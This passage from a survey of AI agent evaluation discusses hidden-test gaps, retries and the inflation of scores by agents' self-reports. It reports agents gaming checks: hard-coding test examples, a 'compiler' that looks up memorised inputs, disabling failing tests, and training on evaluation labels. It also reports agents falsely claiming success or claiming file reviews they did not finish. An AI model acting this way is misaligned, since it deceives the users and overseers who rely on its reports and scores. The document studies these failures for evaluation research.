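Some tasks have no test, and the visible check is a judgment about the work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot on this case. An agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulated population of visitors, which the agent could not access, determined how many people signed up. After each edit, an evaluator accepted the change or restored the previous version.

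The first evaluator relied on the agent's own report. The agent called every edit an improvement, so the evaluator accepted all 18, and 56% of them reduced sign-ups. The second evaluator was a stronger model that read the full files, the edits and its earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject edits that lacked evidence. It rejected about 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

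In the formula, $f$ was 1 for the self-report and 0.40 for the judge. The errors also accumulated, because each accepted change became the starting point for the next. With the self-report, sign-ups rose from about 33 to an average peak of 95, then fell to 77 as the loop accepted harmful edits. With an evaluator that measured them directly, and so could not accept a harmful edit, sign-ups finished at 113.

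The judge did much better on a second task, accepting no false improvements. Success there meant meeting five written requirements, such as including an email field and having exactly three steps. The self-report still had an error rate of 50% because it accepted edits that added nothing. Park and Choi conclude that the judge did poorly on the first task because the files contained no information about how visitors would react. The contrast between the tasks supports this, but the pilot had only three runs of six edits per evaluator on each task, and the judge's 44% is four changes out of nine.

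### Visible examples and unseen tests

Several benchmarks give agents some tests and withhold others, so their results show the gap between visible and hidden scores. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building or improving other agents from a written description. When the task was to build an agent from scratch, the coding agent could test its work on two example cases. The evaluators then ran the finished product on six cases the coding agent had not seen. Eleven of the 50 runs ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one of those runs, the coding agent had written the two examples into the code.

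Some of this gap arises because the unseen cases also tested requirements that appeared in the description but not in the examples, so even a perfect score on the examples was weak evidence of success on the unseen cases. Another group of tasks gives a cleaner comparison because its visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agents worked to improve an existing agent, and the benchmark kept the version with the best visible score. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and applied instructions written for the visible categories. It gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

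The examples were still useful. In a separate experiment on two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues varied how many examples the coding agent received. Going from none to two raised the average score on unseen cases from 0 to 34 for translating scientific PDFs and from 4 to 34 for making slides. As in the formula, access to a check raised true success but left a large gap. Four examples were no better than two, although the averages are rough because each condition had three runs.

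*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group rows, and a hidden test might do both in one query. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden-test scores were 43 to 48 points lower, depending on the search method.

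The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. Always keeping the version with the best visible score gave the widest gap for the Codex agent, but a different search method gave a wider one for OpenCode.

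The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a metric without achieving its purpose. Some cases fit that description, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, but an agent that tried sincerely and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap.

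### Choosing by a validation score

When the visible check is a number, the agent or its developer can keep the version that scores highest. This is the optimistic choosing that Shin and colleagues describe. It makes the winning score too high on average, although the chosen version can still be better than a typical one.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured the real gain on one task, predicting which flights would leave late. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The agents could test their models on a labelled evaluation set, and the researchers then scored the models on a million flights the agents never saw. Choosing the best of three fresh attempts by its evaluation score raised the AUC on the unseen flights by 0.0081 over a single attempt. This gain is smaller than the typical standard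 deviation across repeated runs of the same agent and model, which was about 0.011.

This gain came only from runs that followed the rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke them by training on the evaluation labels or using statistics from the flights they were meant to predict. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, and removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770.

The unseen flights came from the same year as the evaluation set. On flights from the following year, the models kept only about a third of their gain over the starting code. Hiding the test data prevents agents from fitting individual cases, but not from fitting features that the hidden and visible data share.

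A second study, *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker benefit. An agent built prediction models for published scientific problems, scored on a scale where 0 is a trivial predictor and 1 is the published deep-learning model. Single attempts averaged 0.88 over nine tasks. Choosing the best of five attempts by the agent's own validation score gave 0.90, but the difference was not statistically significant. The validation score was only roughly correlated with the test score, which limits how much choosing by it can help.

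### When the check never passes

An agent also has to decide when to stop if nothing passes. In *Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in 102 software-repair tasks, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to edit. They tested eight models in 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. When the obstacle required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, after about eight steps on average. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and reached the step limit in 34.0% of the runs.

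Adding a tool for requesting human help reduced that share to 6.7%. Stopping late could not lower success in these cases, because the agent could not have finished the repair alone. But it wasted computing and gave some agents time to tamper with the check by disabling failing tests or redirecting the test software to a substitute copy of the code. A check altered this way can pass bad work every time, so an official grader needs its own copy of the tests.

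The help tool also caused some agents to stop too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help and submitted an empty patch even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. On tasks with such temporary faults, Terra's success rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The empty patches failed the hidden tests, so these stops lowered true success without inflating any score.

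*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* shows how much success an agent can lose by continuing. The seven agents with recorded judgments called a failing search tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of them rarely acted on this. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it chose to answer only one of those questions at that point. When the scaffold forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

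*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* compares agents at the same step of a run to find out what makes them stop. An agent that acts on its judgments should stop more often after seeing only useless results than after a series that included a useful one. None of the four open models did so without help. Stating a budget shifted the smaller models' answers to the deadline. It also raised the average success rate of one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, from 19% to 33% across all test conditions, while a rule that forced an answer after five useless results raised it only to 24%. An agent that stops because of a deadline can therefore have a higher success rate than one that stops because of the evidence.

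## Retries that the score does not count

Some systems restart a task from scratch, sometimes several times, but record only one result. Anyone who reads the resulting score as pass@1 will overestimate the agent's reliability. An agent that instead revises its work until a visible check passes is still making a single attempt.

A scaffold may restart the agent after a failure, or run several attempts side by side and let a verifier choose which one to submit. The evaluation software may also rerun an attempt that ended in an error, without the evaluator noticing.

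Some scoring rules openly combine attempts. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the documentation for a set of hacking tasks, explains that the original paper ran each task ten times and counted it as solved if any run succeeded. A task that the agent has a 5% chance of solving per run would count as solved about 40% of the time. This is a reasonable way to find out what an agent might manage, but the resulting "overall success rate" is a pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten runs.

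### How fast pass@k grows

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, one minus the chance that all $k$ fail. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into this formula usually gives a result that is far too high. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares this prediction with published results for three coding agents, including USEagent, which was introduced in *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025).

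| Agent | pass@1 | Attempts | Predicted pass@k | Observed pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 5 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 5 | 79.0% | 44.1% |
| Verdent | 76.1% | 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% |

The formula holds for a single task, but tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks gain little from retries because the first attempt usually succeeds, and very hard ones gain little because the later attempts fail too. For two attempts, the error has an exact size. If $\bar p$ is the average of the tasks' success chances $p_i$, then

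$$\text{pass@}2 = 1-(1-\bar p)^2-\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

so the prediction is too high by the variance in difficulty. For larger $k$ the prediction is also too high whenever the chances differ.

USEagent's results are close to what we would see if the agent had a 66% chance per attempt on each of half the tasks and no chance on the rest, which would give a pass@1 of 33% and a pass@5 of 50%. Other mixtures of difficulty would fit about as well, but all of them must include many tasks on which retrying rarely helps.

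Publishing USEagent's pass@5 as its pass@1 would therefore inflate the score by 16 points, far less than the 54 points that the formula predicts. Solving the formula for $p$ using only the 49.5% gives a first-attempt success rate of 13%, not the actual 33%, so pass@1 can only be recovered from a record of the individual attempts.

Verdent's result may have an additional cause, because its three attempts were consecutive and Yang argues that traces of a failed attempt in the agent's context make the next one worse. In Yang's model, the chance of success falls from 76% on the first attempt to 11% on each later one. That fits the observed pass@3, but the model has one free parameter and only one number to match. An agent with a 94% chance on 81% of tasks and no chance on the others would produce the same two scores even if failed attempts had no effect on later ones. Yang does attribute the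 gaps for USEagent and OpenHands to differences in task difficulty, since those agents started afresh on each attempt.

Uncounted retries can also change which model ranks higher. *Bank-World* (2026) gave a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and Opus on 17, but Opus succeeded all eight times on six tasks and Gemini on none. Gemini would rank first if one success in eight attempts were enough, but a bank that needed the same job done correctly every day would prefer Opus.

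*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of freelance jobs, proposes multiplying pass@k by a ceiling below 100%, because time limits and weak tool use can make some jobs impossible no matter how many times an agent tries. The concern is sound, but if the recorded attempts ran under the same limits, the failures already reflect those limits. Multiplying by the ceiling would then count them twice and lower even pass@1.

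### Reruns after an error

Evaluators have good reason to rerun an attempt that a server failure interrupted. The same rerun inflates the score if the agent caused the error. Suppose an attempt succeeds 40% of the time, produces a wrong result 30% of the time and crashes 30% of the time. Rerunning every crash until an attempt finishes raises the success rate to

$$\frac{0.40}{1-0.30} = 57\%.$$

If the evaluator's servers cause the crashes at random, 57% is the right score, and counting the crashes as failures would understate it by 17 points. If the agent's own faulty code causes them, its users will see a 40% success rate, and the reruns have inflated the score by 17 points.

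Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found that the evaluation software for EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of simulated business systems, responded to any error by retrying the whole run up to five times with a fresh seed and keeping only the last run. Khurdi calls this "hidden resampling" and disabled it. An audit found 76 places in 22 files where the code could catch or drop an error. The earlier results were still sound, because a rerun would have broken the numbering of the output folders and triggered a visible failure.

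Inspect has an optional setting that reruns failed episodes and records the original errors. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if only certain inputs trigger a bug, those inputs get "re-rolled" more often and so have more chances to succeed. It advises evaluators to check whether the results of rerun episodes differ significantly from the others.

Benchmarks differ in which errors they count against the agent. *HippoCamp* (2026) reruns episodes that end in unparseable output, an empty answer or a hard timeout, while *MultiVerse* (2026) counts malformed output and exhausted budgets as failures. An agent that often gets stuck until it times out would get extra attempts under *HippoCamp*'s rule.

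Retrying a single failed request to the model's provider is usually harmless, since the agent continues the same attempt. Without these retries, the score can be too low. If 1% of requests fail at random and one failure ends the episode, about 61% of episodes with 50 requests will finish, compared with nearly all of them if each request can be tried up to three times.

Scaffolds differ in how many times they retry a failed request. *PAST-Bench* (2026), which scores a crashed episode as zero, compares several scaffolds running the same model. One, Hermes, makes up to three attempts at a failed request, while the benchmark's own connecting software adds no retries for another, ZeroClaw. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), the software for mobile tasks sends each request once, while the software for Anthropic's models on web tasks tries up to ten times. Some of the difference between two scaffolds' scores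 may therefore come from how they handle network faults.

Refusals are a less clear case, because they come from the model or its provider's filter. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, Inspect's standard agent does not retry refused requests by default, but its "deep agent", which can delegate work to other agents, retries them up to three times. If a filter blocked each attempt at random half the time, it would block all four attempts only about 6% of the time. The retries suit a test of what the model could do without the filter, but they would overstate the success of a product that shows users the first refusal.

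### Retrying until the grader says "correct"

Retries inflate the score most when the official grade determines whether the agent tries again. If each attempt also starts from scratch, the score is exactly pass@k.

Inspect's option to allow several submissions comes close to this procedure, because the grader that checks them also produces the published result. AISI justifies the option by comparing the agent to an engineer who tries several fixes for a bug and runs tests to see which ones work. The comparison holds only where users could give the agent the same tests.

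A small programming error can have the same effect. Until a fix on 1 May 2026, the Inspect version of 3CB used the limit on an agent's turns as the number of scored submissions it could make. An agent meant to have a fixed number of turns could instead submit that many answers and learn each time whether it was wrong. The answers are strings that the agent has to find in a computer system, so the extra submissions probably helped less than they would on a multiple-choice test.

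Early research on self-correction also used feedback from the official grade. Reflexion, a method from 2023, has an agent write a reflection on each failed attempt and read it before trying again. RCI, another method from that year, asks the model to criticise and improve its answer. On reasoning benchmarks, both used the correct answers to decide when to stop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* found that the gains depended on using the correct answers in this way. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with up to two rounds of correction.

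| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopped by the correct answer | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. Without the correct answers, GPT-4's ten-point gain on HotpotQA became a six-point loss. The HotpotQA results are the least certain because they are based on 100 questions.

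GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but random guessing would have produced most of that gain. Each question has five options, so a model that made two more random guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of its wrong answers and reach 87.9%.

The study also compared methods that used the same number of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But a simple majority vote over nine independent responses scored higher, at 88.2%, which suggests that the debate's apparent advantage came from having more responses.

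These were 2023 models, and their difficulty in judging their own reasoning need not carry over to current ones.

### Learning from failure or just another chance

Retries help even when the agent learns nothing from them, so a method meant to learn from failure should beat the same number of plain retries. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) made this comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The simplest baseline called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests in the problem description. A second baseline, "warming", also made the model's output more random with each retry.

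Warming's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS, which searches through alternative solutions, cost over 50 times more. None of the papers introducing these agents had reported cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that planning and reflection had not yet proved useful on this benchmark, though they might on harder ones.

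In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) extended the test to newer models and to methods that keep notes from failed attempts. They used MiniWoB, a collection of small browser tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each method had up to six attempts per task and stopped at the first success. All methods shared the same first attempt, so luck on that attempt could not favour one method over another. Plain retry started each new attempt with no record of earlier failures.

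| Model and benchmark | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
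| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% | 58% |

Reflexion beat plain retry in four of the six settings, ACE in five and Dynamic Cheatsheet in two. Bai and colleagues had to adapt ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which normally carry lessons from one task to the next. In the team's own method, VEX², a model decides how to divide the remaining attempts between improving a known approach and trying new ones. VEX² beat plain retry in all six settings, although the 95% intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX included zero gain.

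Learning from failure can therefore help, sometimes a great deal. Reflexion's 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop has an interval from 8 to 25 points. But much of the improvement over a first attempt needs no learning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 75.5% of the MiniWoB cases on its first attempt and 87.3% with plain retry. Compared only with the first attempt, Reflexion would appear to gain 13.4 points, of which 11.8 came from trying again. (Treating all the cases as equally hard, the independence formula would predict over 99.9% after six attempts.)

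In a rerun of one of Reflexion's original tests, GPT-4o mini answered 36% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly on the first attempt. After up to five attempts, it reached 50% with plain retry and 49% with reflections.

Each run stopped at its first official success, so all these figures are success rates with feedback from the environment. They allow a fair comparison between methods, but an agent that can't detect when it has succeeded would score lower.

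The same comparison matters for systems that automatically rewrite an agent's scaffold. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that, at comparable budgets, these systems did worse than using more computing on the tasks, even without counting the computing used to rewrite the scaffold.

### Retrying on the agent's own verdict

An agent can also judge its own work and start over if the judgment is negative. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) works out what this can achieve for robots. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and an evaluator judges it correctly with probability $\alpha$. The robot retries after a negative verdict, which has probability

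$$r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha .$$

It accepts a true success with probability $p\alpha$ on each attempt it makes, so the chance of doing so within $k$ attempts is

$$p\alpha\,(1 + r + \dots + r^{k-1}) = p\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}.$$

The value of a retry depends on how well the system can recognise success. With $p = 0.2$ and five attempts, a perfect evaluator gives the full pass@5 of 67%, one that is right 90% of the time gives 54%, and one that is right half the time gives 19%. The last result is slightly worse than a single attempt because the evaluator sometimes rejects all five attempts.

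*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a successor to τ-bench and on AppWorld, where agents operate apps by writing code. Before the test, the agent's own model designed a set of judges from public material such as the company's policy, without being given correct answers. The judges then stayed fixed. If they rejected the agent's first attempt, it made a second using their feedback. The system submitted the second attempt only if the judges passed it or scored it clearly higher than the first.

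In the experiment that tested each component, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 89.5% of tasks with the full system and 81.7% without the second attempt, a drop of 7.8 points. On the customer-service tasks, the drop was 14.9 points. The second attempt was the only component whose removal lowered the score in all five repeats. In a separate five-repeat comparison, the system scored 6.0 points higher than the plain agent, but the interval for that difference just included zero.

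The judges were so strict that in one set of runs they passed only 6% of the airline tasks, although the agent succeeded on 66%. Under the robot formula, such strictness would discard good work. It did little harm here because the system kept the first attempt unless a later one was clearly better. Success on airline tasks rose from 62% for the first attempt to 66% for the submitted one.

Such a score is a valid pass@1 for the whole system, which submits one result per task and chooses it without seeing the official grade. Reporting it as the underlying agent's pass@1 would overstate that agent's success rate, because its first attempts scored lower. Counting a task as solved if either attempt was correct would inflate the score further. In a single run of Claude Opus 4.8 on telecom tasks, where the judges could not tell good attempts from bad ones, this would have added 18.4 points.

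Asgari and colleagues did not give the plain agent the extra computing that their system uses for its judges, memory and second attempts. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether using that computing in another way would have raised the success rate more.

### When retries belong in the score

Retries are part of an agent's ability if the deployed system would also make them, using the same information. A coding product that makes three attempts and submits the one that passes the customer's tests should be scored on that submission alone. An evaluator can do this by running the whole procedure once per task and applying the official grader only to the submission.

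Reporting a score over several attempts is also fine if it is labeled as one. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, uses pass@1 for its leaderboard and reports pass@8 separately as an "indicative ceiling". *ThunderSync* (2026) reports pass@3 from three attempts that share no feedback, and does not add a fourth attempt based on the verifier's results.

The number of attempts should be reported because retries concentrate on the tasks where they help least. In the simplified version of USEagent's results, where half the tasks are impossible, an agent that tries each task once makes 3.0 attempts per task solved. Allowing up to five attempts, with a perfect signal of when to stop, raises the success rate from 33% to 50%, but it also raises the number of attempts per task solved to 6.5, because the agent always makes all five attempts at the impossible tasks.

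A failed attempt can cause other problems too. Benchmarks reset the environment before each retry, which is easy in a simulation. In real use, the customer would have to repeat the conversation, and someone would have to undo whatever the first attempt changed. As Khurdi points out, an agent with write access to a live system cannot simply discard a wrong action and generate another. If the first attempt cancelled the wrong booking or emailed the wrong person, a successful second attempt does not make the episode a success for the user.

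## Completion as reported by the agent

Much of the work that people give to agents has no official grader, so the easiest substitute is the agent's own statement that it has finished. Counting these statements as successes lets the agent grade itself. The reported success rate is then inflated by false successes, which are claims of completion that the state of the environment contradicts, and lowered when an agent finishes a task without saying so.

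### The claimed success rate

Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $a$ the chance that it claims success after succeeding, and $b$ the chance that it claims success after failing. The claimed success rate is

$$C = pa + (1-p)b,$$

and it differs from the true rate by

$$C - p = (1-p)b - p(1-a).$$

The first term on the right is the share of episodes in which the agent falsely claims success, and the second is the share in which it succeeds without claiming to. The two errors can cancel, so the claimed rate may be close to the true rate even when many individual claims are wrong.

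Some published data on airline customer service show the likely size of the effect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed graded episodes from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In the airline tasks, 1,404 of 1,797 episodes succeeded, or 78%, and Advani labelled 45% of the failures as false successes. If the agents had claimed all of their successes and exactly those failures, the claimed rate would have been

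$$0.78 \times 1 + 0.22 \times 0.45 \approx 88\%.$$

This is an illustration, because the study did not measure $a$. It also left 17% of the airline failures unclassified, and if those were also claims of success, the figure would be 92%.

The formula can also be written as $C = b + (a-b)p$, so if two agents have the same $a$ and $b$, the difference between their claimed rates is $a-b$ times the true difference. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.45$, a 20-point lead shrinks to 11 points. If an agent claims success equally often after successes and failures, $C$ equals $a$ regardless of $p$.

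Some browser agents come close to that extreme. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Of the six agents that read pages as text, four ended 99% to 100% of the altered runs by signaling completion, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Counting that signal as success would score all four at about 100%.

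*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both $a$ and $b$. Agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code, and each made three attempts at 25 tasks. When an agent chose to stop, it reported whether the task was complete, and a hidden verifier then graded the attempt without showing the agent the result. The last column applies the formula to the three most successful agents.

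| Agent | True success | Claimed after success ($a$) | Claimed after failure ($b$) | Claimed rate ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 73.3% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, shared scaffold | 49.3% | 97.3% | 34.2% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 45.3% | 88.2% | 26.8% | 54.7% |

Scoring by the agents' own claims would inflate GPT-6 Astra's score by about 3 points and Claude Opus 5's score in the shared scaffold by 16, cutting Astra's lead from 24 points to 11. Opus 5 made fewer false claims in Claude Code than in the shared scaffold and left more of its successes unclaimed, both of which lowered its claimed rate. The values of $b$ are rough because these agents had only 20 to 41 failures each.

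### False success in customer service and everyday apps

Advani's main data set contains 9,876 tau2-bench episodes by eight models, of which 1,730 failed. A program sorted the failures by searching the agent's closing message for certain phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither were classed as ambiguous. Human labels matched the program's in 91.5% of 200 episodes checked from the two clear groups.

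| Domain | True success | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | Claimed rate if $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 38% | 88% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 28% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | 79% | 89% |

The last column repeats the illustration for each domain. Telecom's 11-point lead in true success almost disappears there, because telecom agents rarely claimed success after failing. In telecom, the simulated customer can also operate the device and check whether a fix worked, whereas only the agent can change the records in the other two domains. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but does not treat the comparison as proof. The comparison rests on a single domain with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways.

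The share of failures that were false successes also differed widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which often reasoned that the requested action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

An episode in these data can be a false success even if the agent's closing message is true. For example, an agent may truthfully write that it has cancelled a booking when the airline's policy forbade the cancellation. The database then fails the official check, but the message still contains a phrase from the list. Whether the message is true does not affect the claimed success rate, but it matters when judging the agent's honesty.

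A second data set, from AppWorld, doesn't require interpreting prose because agents finish by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database. Automatic tests check the outcome. Of 1,879 failed episodes with a recorded status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The models were older, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

That percentage depends heavily on which episodes are counted. Advani excluded episodes with no status, as well as two scaffolds that never wrote "fail", since their status could not be used to tell good work from bad. In the two remaining scaffolds, 1,042 of 3,510 episodes had no status. If all of those failed, the share of failures after which agents claimed success drops from 76% to 49%. Agents would still have claimed success in 57% of all episodes and achieved it in 17%.

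### Reviews that skip files

An agent can also misreport how much of the work it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to measure this. It has five file-review tasks, including a security audit and a review of a set of mathematical proofs. Every task was feasible because the files fit within every model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and all the tools worked. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

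The team tested 12 models in 1,140 runs and checked the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as covered if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, 67.9% of the runs missed at least one file. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of covered files.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of planted defects missed |
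|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, with shares ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The true rate of full reviews was 32%. Counting explicit claims would put it at 68%, assuming every agent that covered all the files said so. Treating silence as a claim of full review would raise it to 87%.

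Each task contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these at 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, so the false claim did not cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and only 2% otherwise. The false claim keeps the user from knowing that someone should look again. Nearly three in five missed defects were in misleading runs.

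In a separate experiment with six models, instructing the agent to divide the review among subagents raised the share of complete reviews but did not make the reports on incomplete ones more accurate. The agent claimed to have completed half of the incomplete reviews, and 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model.

These percentages come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary use. It reports at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions.

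*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, used overlapping data and found severe overselling in a much lower 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two results are compatible because the 37% includes any claim that goes beyond the evidence, while the 1.8% includes only overselling that was flagrant or had serious consequences, and excludes honest mistakes. Neither figure can serve as $b$, because an agent can finish a task and still describe some part of it wrongly.

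### When a judge accepts the claim

Where no automatic grader exists, evaluators often use a second language model to judge from the record of an episode whether the agent succeeded. That record usually includes the agent's own account of what it did. If the account influences the judgment, the grade is not independent of the agent's claims.

Suppose the judge passes a share $s$ of real successes, a share $f_1$ of failures that the agent claims as successes, and a share $f_0$ of failures that it does not. The judged success rate is

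$$J = ps + (1-p)\big[b f_1 + (1-b) f_0\big].$$

A judge that accepts every claim of success and rejects everything else reproduces $C$. A judge that passed every real success, half of the false claims and no other failures would score the airline tasks at 83%, halfway between the true 78% and the claimed 88%. Readers could not tell from the published score that five of its points came from false claims in the agents' closing messages.

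Advani tested whether five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could tell false successes from real ones. Scores are AUROC values, which here give the chance that a judge assigns a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result in any condition was 0.64. Telling the judge to work through a checklist did not help, and neither did giving it the task's full specification, including the expected actions. Missing information therefore cannot fully explain the poor results.

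Advani's explanation is that the judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. They gave lower failure scores to messages that asserted success than to messages that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the agent's actions also differed between the two kinds of episode. In a small but more direct experiment, Advani had messages that admitted failure rewritten as confident claims of success and left the actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. But removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the message explains only part of the judges' poor performance.

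The paper also reports that judges reached only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is not good evidence that they fail there. The test compared false successes with honest failures, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was "no" in both groups, so a perfect judge would have no reason to score the two groups differently.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges with human experts on the records of web agents. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the episodes each judge passed had failed. Whether such a judge inflates the overall success rate also depends on how many real successes it rejects. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders made the opposite error and rejected successful episodes over trivial differences, so replacing a judge with fixed rules can make the reported rate too low. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce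 Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that false passes are the more dangerous error because they certify agents that do not work. It proposes deriving the judge's instructions from episodes with known outcomes.

Newer judges can do far better when they check specific claims against the record. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that picks out each checkable claim in a report and looks for supporting evidence in the agent's earlier actions. On 419 real reports it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms in both the faithful and the unfaithful group. The same model scored about 80% when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Advani's results for older judges may therefore not apply to current ones. But the detector checks whether a report matches the record, not whether the task succeeded. If an agent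 fails a task but its work passes an inadequate test, a report that accurately says the test passed still counts as faithful.

### Success that the agent never reports

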